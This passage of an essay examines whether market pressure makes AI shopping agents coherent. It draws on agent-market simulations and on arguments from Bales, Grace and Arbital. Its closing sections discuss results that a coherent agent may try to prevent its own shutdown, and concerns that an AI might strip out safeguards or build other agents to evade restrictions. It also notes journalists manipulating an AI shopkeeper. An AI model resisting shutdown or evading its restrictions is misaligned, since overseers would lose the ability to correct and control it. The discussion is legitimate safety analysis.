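The principal may not notice either kind of behaviour. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* notes that a customer can't see whether her agent found the best offer or favoured a sponsored product. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when Haiku bought from Opus and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. The goods sometimes differed, so the prices aren't strictly comparable. People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, rated their deals as just as fair as people represented by Opus did.

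People overlook their own losses too, as many gym members did. Losses are easier to overlook when an agent chooses for them, because the customer never sees the offers that the agent turned down.

Someone with records from many customers would have a much better chance of spotting the problem. Suppose the price paid for a product normally varies around a fair price with a standard deviation of $5. An average overcharge of 50 cents would then equal two standard errors after about 400 purchases. The household would need two years of receipts to reach that number, while a developer with records of a million purchases a year would need three and a half hours of data. The large number of copies therefore helps the developer as well as the seller, provided the developer keeps the records and knows what a fair price is.

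### Comparing offers

Competition stops a money pump if the chooser can get rival offers and each trade costs little. This is the best reason to expect agents to lose less than people do. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to collect and compare many quotes at far lower cost than a person could, and to reduce what firms earn from customers' mistakes, such as choosing the wrong phone plan. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) argues that agents can make search cheaper and more informative, since they can ask a seller detailed questions before buying.

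An agent that can compare a hundred offers may not do so, and in Microsoft's simulated market, agents usually took the first one. Shahidi and colleagues note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely failed to do so. Firms may make their prices harder to compare, and will have stronger incentives to find and exploit agents' decision rules.

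It also matters who owns the agent. A shopping site's own agent may steer customers towards products that are profitable for the site. A customer could use an independent agent instead, but Rothschild warns that platforms may restrict outside agents to make it hard for customers to leave.

Better choices may not help customers if sellers respond. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, simulates two sellers that set their prices and the complexity of their contracts. An AI buyer with a calculator picked the best offer 84% of the time, while one shown each contract's verified total price did so 69% of the time. But once the sellers chose their strategies, customers' worst-case benefit was higher with the verified totals (53 units) than with the calculator (33 units).

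A buyer can fare this badly while making few mistakes if those mistakes come at prices that are especially profitable for sellers. But the ranking is uncertain, because the advantage of verified totals ranged from −13 to 34 units when Ning repeated the calculation on resampled sets of contracts. Ning also cautions that sellers won't necessarily find a mistake they could profit from.

### Reading the contract, and acting on it

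If AI agents reliably read every clause and added up the total, a firm would gain nothing by moving $30 from the visible price to the small print, because the agents would still count it.

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car-rental market in which AI models played the renters, their assistants and six sellers. Each rental came with an add-on that the renter had to cancel before a deadline. AI renters without assistants read some of the terms on 82.5% of days, whereas field research found that only 0.1–1% of human shoppers open a software licence. But these AI renters cancelled in time on only 36% of rentals. An assistant with permission to cancel raised this to 97%.

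These renters mostly failed to act on what they had read. People seldom read the terms, so an assistant might help them more than it helped these renters. Sellers can also make it harder to act. When renters could cancel only by phone, the success rate with an assistant fell to 13%.

Assistants saved their users $13.70 a day when sellers kept their terms fixed, and $8.70 once sellers adapted by raising the daily rate and cutting fees. About $3.70 of the $8.70 came from making sure the renter got a car instead of having to take taxis.

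If fewer customers pay hidden fees, sellers should raise visible prices, and people without assistants should pay more overall. A simpler version of the model predicted an extra $3.60 a day. In the full simulation the increase was only $0.40, with a confidence interval from −$0.60 to $1.30, partly because sellers dropped some of the fees entirely. People without assistants paid more in some of the simulation's seven versions and less in others, depending on whether AI models or fixed rules played each role, which models were used and who set the fees. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of what real rental companies would do.

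### Corrections, budgets and approvals

A developer can correct every copy of a model with one update, whereas people learn individually and forget. Credit-card holders who had learned to avoid a fee, for example, gradually went back to paying it. Newer models do make fewer simple mistakes. Allouah and colleagues found that when one product was 1% cheaper than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o about 25% of the time, while later models did better. But an update can also give every copy a new flaw, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for products in the top row.

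Principals can limit the damage without fixing the agent. A budget caps the loss, and a log gives someone a chance to find it later. It is harder to judge how much approvals help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 22 people did some tasks themselves and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing others. The share who avoided the manipulative design was higher with supervision in ten of the 16 tasks and lower in two. In the other four, everyone avoided it either way. For a harmful default setting, the share was 33% when people did the task themselves and 80% when they supervised the agent.

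The supervisors did better partly because they stopped the task whenever the agent did something unexpected. They were slightly less likely to notice a manipulative design than when they worked alone, because they tended to look only at what the agent had chosen. Someone who has to approve 200 purchases a year will probably be less attentive than a paid volunteer who watches eight. Checking each purchase properly would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

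### What happens to an agent that loses money

In the theory of market selection, inaccurate traders lose influence because they lose wealth. A shopping agent usually has no wealth of its own. If it wastes $100 of a household's money each year, the household can cover the loss from its income, and the agent can keep shopping. It stops shopping for the household only if the household switches to another agent or the developer withdraws the model.

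Customers could drop an agent much faster than it would go bankrupt. An investor with slightly wrong forecasts may take most of a century to lose half her relative wealth, but a customer can change agents in a minute. The customer might also never switch, if she doesn't notice the loss or likes the agent for other reasons. One copy's losses don't reduce the number of other copies, since a developer can make more at almost no cost.

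An agent that reinvests the money in a trading account is closer to Ada and Ben, because its losses leave it with less to bet. Even then, its principal can top up the account, or keep what is left and switch to a better agent. So it is unclear whether selection will work faster on agents than on people.

### Which findings carry over?

| Finding about people | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
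| Wording and position affect choices | Yes, but the details differ | A sentence that attracts one model can put off another |
| Money pumps are rare because one person's preferences are costly to learn | In part | A seller can test a model cheaply and use the result on many copies, but spending rules can block repeated trades |
| People soon escape an obvious money pump | In part | An agent may not remember its losses, but its developer can correct every copy |
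| Competition protects buyers who compare offers | Yes, if the agent does compare them | Comparing is cheap for agents, but many accept the first offer |
| Firms profit from charges that customers overlook | In part | An agent can read every clause, but sellers can make it hard to cancel |
| Inaccurate traders lose their share of wealth | Only where the agent reinvests its account | A shopping agent spends its principal's money |
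| People with salaries can keep losing for years | In part | The principal can keep paying, but can also replace the agent |

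## Do markets give developers a reason to build coherent agents?

A developer can replace an agent that loses its customers' money, but the replacement won't necessarily be more coherent. People who predict that capable AI agents will be coherent assume that work on reducing losses will also remove incoherence. Bales calls the two premises of their argument exploitability (someone could lead any agent that breaks an axiom into a sure loss) and avoidance (advanced AI won't be open to such losses). He adds a third, informativeness (knowing that an AI acts as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do).

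Bales rejects all three. Exploitability fails for continuity, where philosophers have found only an almost-money-pump. It may fail more widely, because EJT points out that Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume complete preferences, so they don't show that an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Bales suspects that a money pump for completeness works if the aim is to predict behaviour, so Bales and EJT disagree on this point.

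We can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it is coherent, because any behaviour maximises expected utility for some set of preferences. The AI researcher Rohin Shah had pressed this objection, and *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates it with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't money-pumped her, since she wanted a few days in Paris. We can identify a sure loss from a list of trades only if we already know what the agent wanted.

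Market evidence bears mainly on avoidance.

### Why a capable agent might stay exploitable

The argument that AI systems will avoid being exploitable is that developers put a great deal of effort into making them competent. They work on the systems directly, keep the versions that do best, and increasingly use AI to improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this effort should make it less exploitable. Bales accepts that it will have some effect, but doubts that it will produce an agent nobody could exploit.

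Company boards are one of his reasons. Suppose three directors are choosing a site for a warehouse. Alice ranks Hull first, then Leeds, then York. Bob's order is Leeds, York, Hull, and Carol's is York, Hull, Leeds. By two votes to one, the board prefers Leeds to York, York to Hull, and Hull to Leeds. These preferences form a cycle, so the board is incoherent even though each director is coherent. Yet companies in highly competitive industries still decide by majority vote, so either the danger from such incoherence is small or the benefits of voting outweigh it.

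The danger is small because, to pump this board, someone would have to control all three sites, know how each director ranks them, and persuade the board to keep paying to change its mind. The example doesn't show how often real boards vote in circles, though. If they rarely do, their survival is little evidence that a board can vote in circles and survive.

An exploiter of AI agents also needs knowledge, a motive and the means. If an agent has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them. Someone determined to take the agent's money has easier methods, such as lying to it or trading on information it lacks. The journalists who persuaded Anthropic's AI shopkeeper to give away a PlayStation would have had the same opportunity even if its preferences had satisfied every coherence axiom.

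Making an agent coherent also takes engineering time. Engineers who spend a month removing circular preferences can't spend that month teaching the agent to compare delivery charges. Coherence can require a lot of computation too. A shop with 30 products offers more than a billion possible baskets, and an agent can't simply add up the values of the individual products, because a printer is worth little without ink. Bales notes that the problem becomes manageable if the agent ignores enough detail, but then it may ignore something the customer cares about.

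More intelligence may even make agents less coherent. Bales cites research suggesting that many animals come closer to obeying the axioms than humans do. A creature that notices more differences between its options has more preferences to keep consistent. The comparison is only suggestive, because an animal with few options has few chances to contradict itself.

### Where pressure towards coherence would come from

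Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* makes the best case on the other side. Its example is an agent that spends $150 on taxis between three cities and ends up where it started. The waste is obvious without a theory of rationality. The agent's programmers will see the bill and want to fix the problem, the agent may notice it too, and a training process that rewards good results will discourage the behavior. On this view, if humans can predict a large incoherence in advance, it is easy enough to detect that someone or something will have removed it.

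Arbital allows for exceptions. Removing an incoherence that does no damage may not be worth even a little computing power, and a development process might reliably overlook a particular kind of incoherence. This could happen in consumer markets, because developers who respond only to complaints will overlook losses that customers never see.

An AI that redesigns itself may not want to remove a circular preference, although Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to remove even the flaws that nobody was exploiting. Suppose it prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. To make its successor coherent, it has to drop or reverse one of these preferences. If the successor prefers apples to quinces, it will pay to swap a quince for an apple. The original prefers quinces to apples, so by its preferences the successor is paying to be worse off. Bales counts this as another disadvantage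 of coherence. It matters only if the original really holds all three preferences and doesn't regard the circle as a mistake.

Grace takes a position between these two. She describes three ways an agent could come under pressure to become coherent: it may reform itself, its makers may reform it, or more coherent rivals may beat it. In one of her examples, Assistant-Bot buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 for added morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that excludes the morning classes, which wastes $52 a year compared with the original deal.

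Assistant-Bot might conceivably enjoy agreeing with salespeople, in which case it has lost nothing by its own standard, but the user has still lost $52. Grace points out that users and makers who want money have their own reasons to change the bot.

Grace concludes in her page for AI Impacts that there is a "non-zero pressure" towards coherence, which might be too weak to matter in many cases. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still break the independence axiom. As she acknowledges, human history is a poor guide to how quickly AI will change, because computers have learned in decades to do things that took humans far longer.

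### Coherence or obedience?

Makers and users may want to change an AI even if it is coherent, so the pressure they exert is not quite pressure towards coherence. In another of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be perfectly coherent, since the axioms allow it to value balls more on Tuesdays. But you and the AI together have done worse than you could have, so you will want to change the AI.

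The developer's goal in such a case is to match the agent's preferences to its customer's, which makes the agent only as coherent as the customer. Dora chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, and an agent that copied her answers would do the same. A developer could sell her an agent that corrects such conflicts, but it would sometimes have to overrule her, and she might prefer one that doesn't.

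### What customers reward

Customers can judge an agent by whether it completes the task, what it costs, and any losses they notice. All three can indirectly favour coherence. For example, an agent that keeps switching between laptops won't complete the purchase. But the agents in Visa's test often failed because they hadn't found out what the customer needed. A developer will probably attract more customers by making the agent ask about the return window than by checking its preferences for cycles.

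The developer's incentive to fix incoherence can be weak, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a million customers each pay £100 a year for an agent that makes 200 purchases for them, and an incoherence costs them 5p per purchase, or £10 million a year in total. If one customer in a hundred notices and leaves, the developer loses £1 million a year. Suppose also that the developer could remove the flaw with an extra check that costs 1p per purchase, or £2 million a year. The check would save customers £8 million more than it costs, but the developer would be spending £2 million to keep £1 million of revenue.

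The developer could raise its price by £2 and advertise the check, but customers would have to believe in a loss they had never seen. An honest bank has much the same difficulty explaining its rivals' overdraft fees. Large business customers are more likely to pay for the check. A company that makes 200 million purchases a year through an agent would lose the whole £10 million itself, and could afford to audit the agent before signing a contract.

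### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong version of the prediction about markets is that others will exploit any incoherence until it disappears. The weak version is that incoherence will become less common where it is costly and someone can see the cost.

The strong claim requires that someone finds the flaw, that exploiting it pays, and that the losses then remove it. Sometimes the first two conditions hold, as when traders made about $40 million in sure profits from inconsistent prices on Polymarket. But no trader collected the roughly $50 they could have made from a typical inconsistent grocery shopper over two years. Losses also don't reliably remove the loser, whatever the flaw. Most of India's heaviest losers in derivatives kept trading, and gyms kept collecting fees from members who had stopped coming. In asset market theory, an incoherent trader like Cleo can even take nearly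 all the wealth of a coherent trader whose beliefs are further from the truth.

Some flaws are more profitable to look for in AI agents, because one discovery works on many copies. This supports the strong claim up to a point. But a seller who has found a flaw has a reason to take only a little at a time, so that the flaw lasts.

Suppose a developer looks for overcharging in its records, and fixes the flaw once the average overcharge, d, reaches two standard errors above zero. If ordinary price variation has a standard deviation of σ, this takes 4σ²/d² purchases, by which time the seller has collected

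d × 4σ²/d² = 4σ²/d.

With a standard deviation of $5, a seller who overcharges by 50 cents per purchase collects $200 over 400 purchases before the developer can detect the overcharge. A seller who overcharges by 5 cents can collect $2,000, but over 40,000 purchases. Monitoring therefore removes large flaws quickly but may leave small ones in place for a long time.

The weak claim fits the evidence better. Volunteers who faced an obvious money pump usually escaped within a couple of rounds. Newer shopping models are less likely than older ones to choose the more expensive of two otherwise identical products, a mistake that any developer can test for. Anthropic's shop did better in its second phase, after obvious losses in the first.

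Yet a cheap repair, such as showing Claudius what its stock had cost, can reduce losses without making the agent coherent. Each such repair leaves the developer with less reason to make a more thorough one. For example, once software blocks an agent from buying back what it has sold, the developer may have no further commercial reason to remove the agent's circular preferences.

Bales's conclusion is close to the weak claim. He thinks exploitation may push AI towards acting as if it maximises expected utility, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. Such pressure could make an agent consistent about the price of printers without changing its other preferences.

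### What a designer could build

A designer could try to make an agent coherent in everything. This would protect it even from money pumps and Dutch books that nobody has thought of yet, but it would take more computation and testing than any other option. It may also make a capable agent harder to switch off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a result that Elliott Thornley published in 2024. If an agent's preferences are transitive, don't depend on what else is on offer, and meet several other conditions, it will try to prevent its own shutdown whenever it expects to do more good by running, and try to cause it whenever it expects to do more good by stopping. A shopping agent with £20 to spend has few ways to do either, so this risk matters more for powerful systems.

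A cheaper option is to impose coherence only where money is at stake. The software could store one value for each product and use it for every offer, whether it comes by email or web form. It could also ask for related forecasts together, which removed nearly all of the bookmaker's profit in one test of a model. But it is hard to identify every choice that involves money, and an agent can lose money through any that the designer leaves unpriced. An agent with perfectly consistent product prices might pay £5 to move a delivery from Thursday to Tuesday, then accept £2 to move it back, losing £3. When Anthropic gave its shopkeeper a manager, discounts fell but refunds and store credits rose.

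The remaining option is to depart from the axioms on purpose and add safeguards. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving up the continuity axiom so that a robot can be useful and still accept being switched off. The robot ranks its options by its highest-priority criterion and uses lower-priority criteria only to break ties. If the highest priority is obeying a shutdown instruction, no amount of success at the task can outweigh it.

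A robot that strictly put obedience first would also spend its whole budget to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of disobeying. This is the almost-money-pump for continuity, and a seller of expensive off-switches could profit from it. A spending limit would cap the loss, as long as the robot didn't treat the limit as another obstacle to obedience.

An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by following EJT's rule of refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

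The rule works less well when these assumptions fail. For example, the chooser from the first money pump prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She swaps A for C, and then has to refuse B because it is worse than the A she gave up. If the trader offers B again, she breaks the rule whether she takes it or keeps C, since C is worse than the B she has just refused.

Deployed agents seldom know which offers are coming. Suppose an agent turns down a £50 train ticket because it expects a cheaper one, and the fare rises to £60. If the customer has to travel, the agent should pay £60, but a rule against accepting anything worse than an option it has refused would forbid this. A rule against reversing any trade at a loss would likewise stop an agent that sold a bicycle for £40 from buying it back for more if the customer then needed it. To follow the first rule, separate copies of an agent would also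 have to share a record of what each had turned down.

Making an exception for new information would solve the ticket problem, but a seller could then try to invent such information. The agent could instead ask the customer to approve each exception, though this would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

A designer also has to keep a deliberate departure from coherence in place. Arbital warns that training may tend to remove it and that the agent may try to, and suggests that it might last only if the agent can't modify itself or build other agents. Omohundro thought a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways around such restrictions, for example by building another agent to do what it was not allowed to do. Commercial pressure seems less of a threat to an incoherence that a safeguard has made harmless, since customers have no reason to pay for its removal. The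 safeguard is more exposed to that pressure, because a customer who misses a train when her agent won't pay another £10 will notice, and the developer may respond by loosening the rule.
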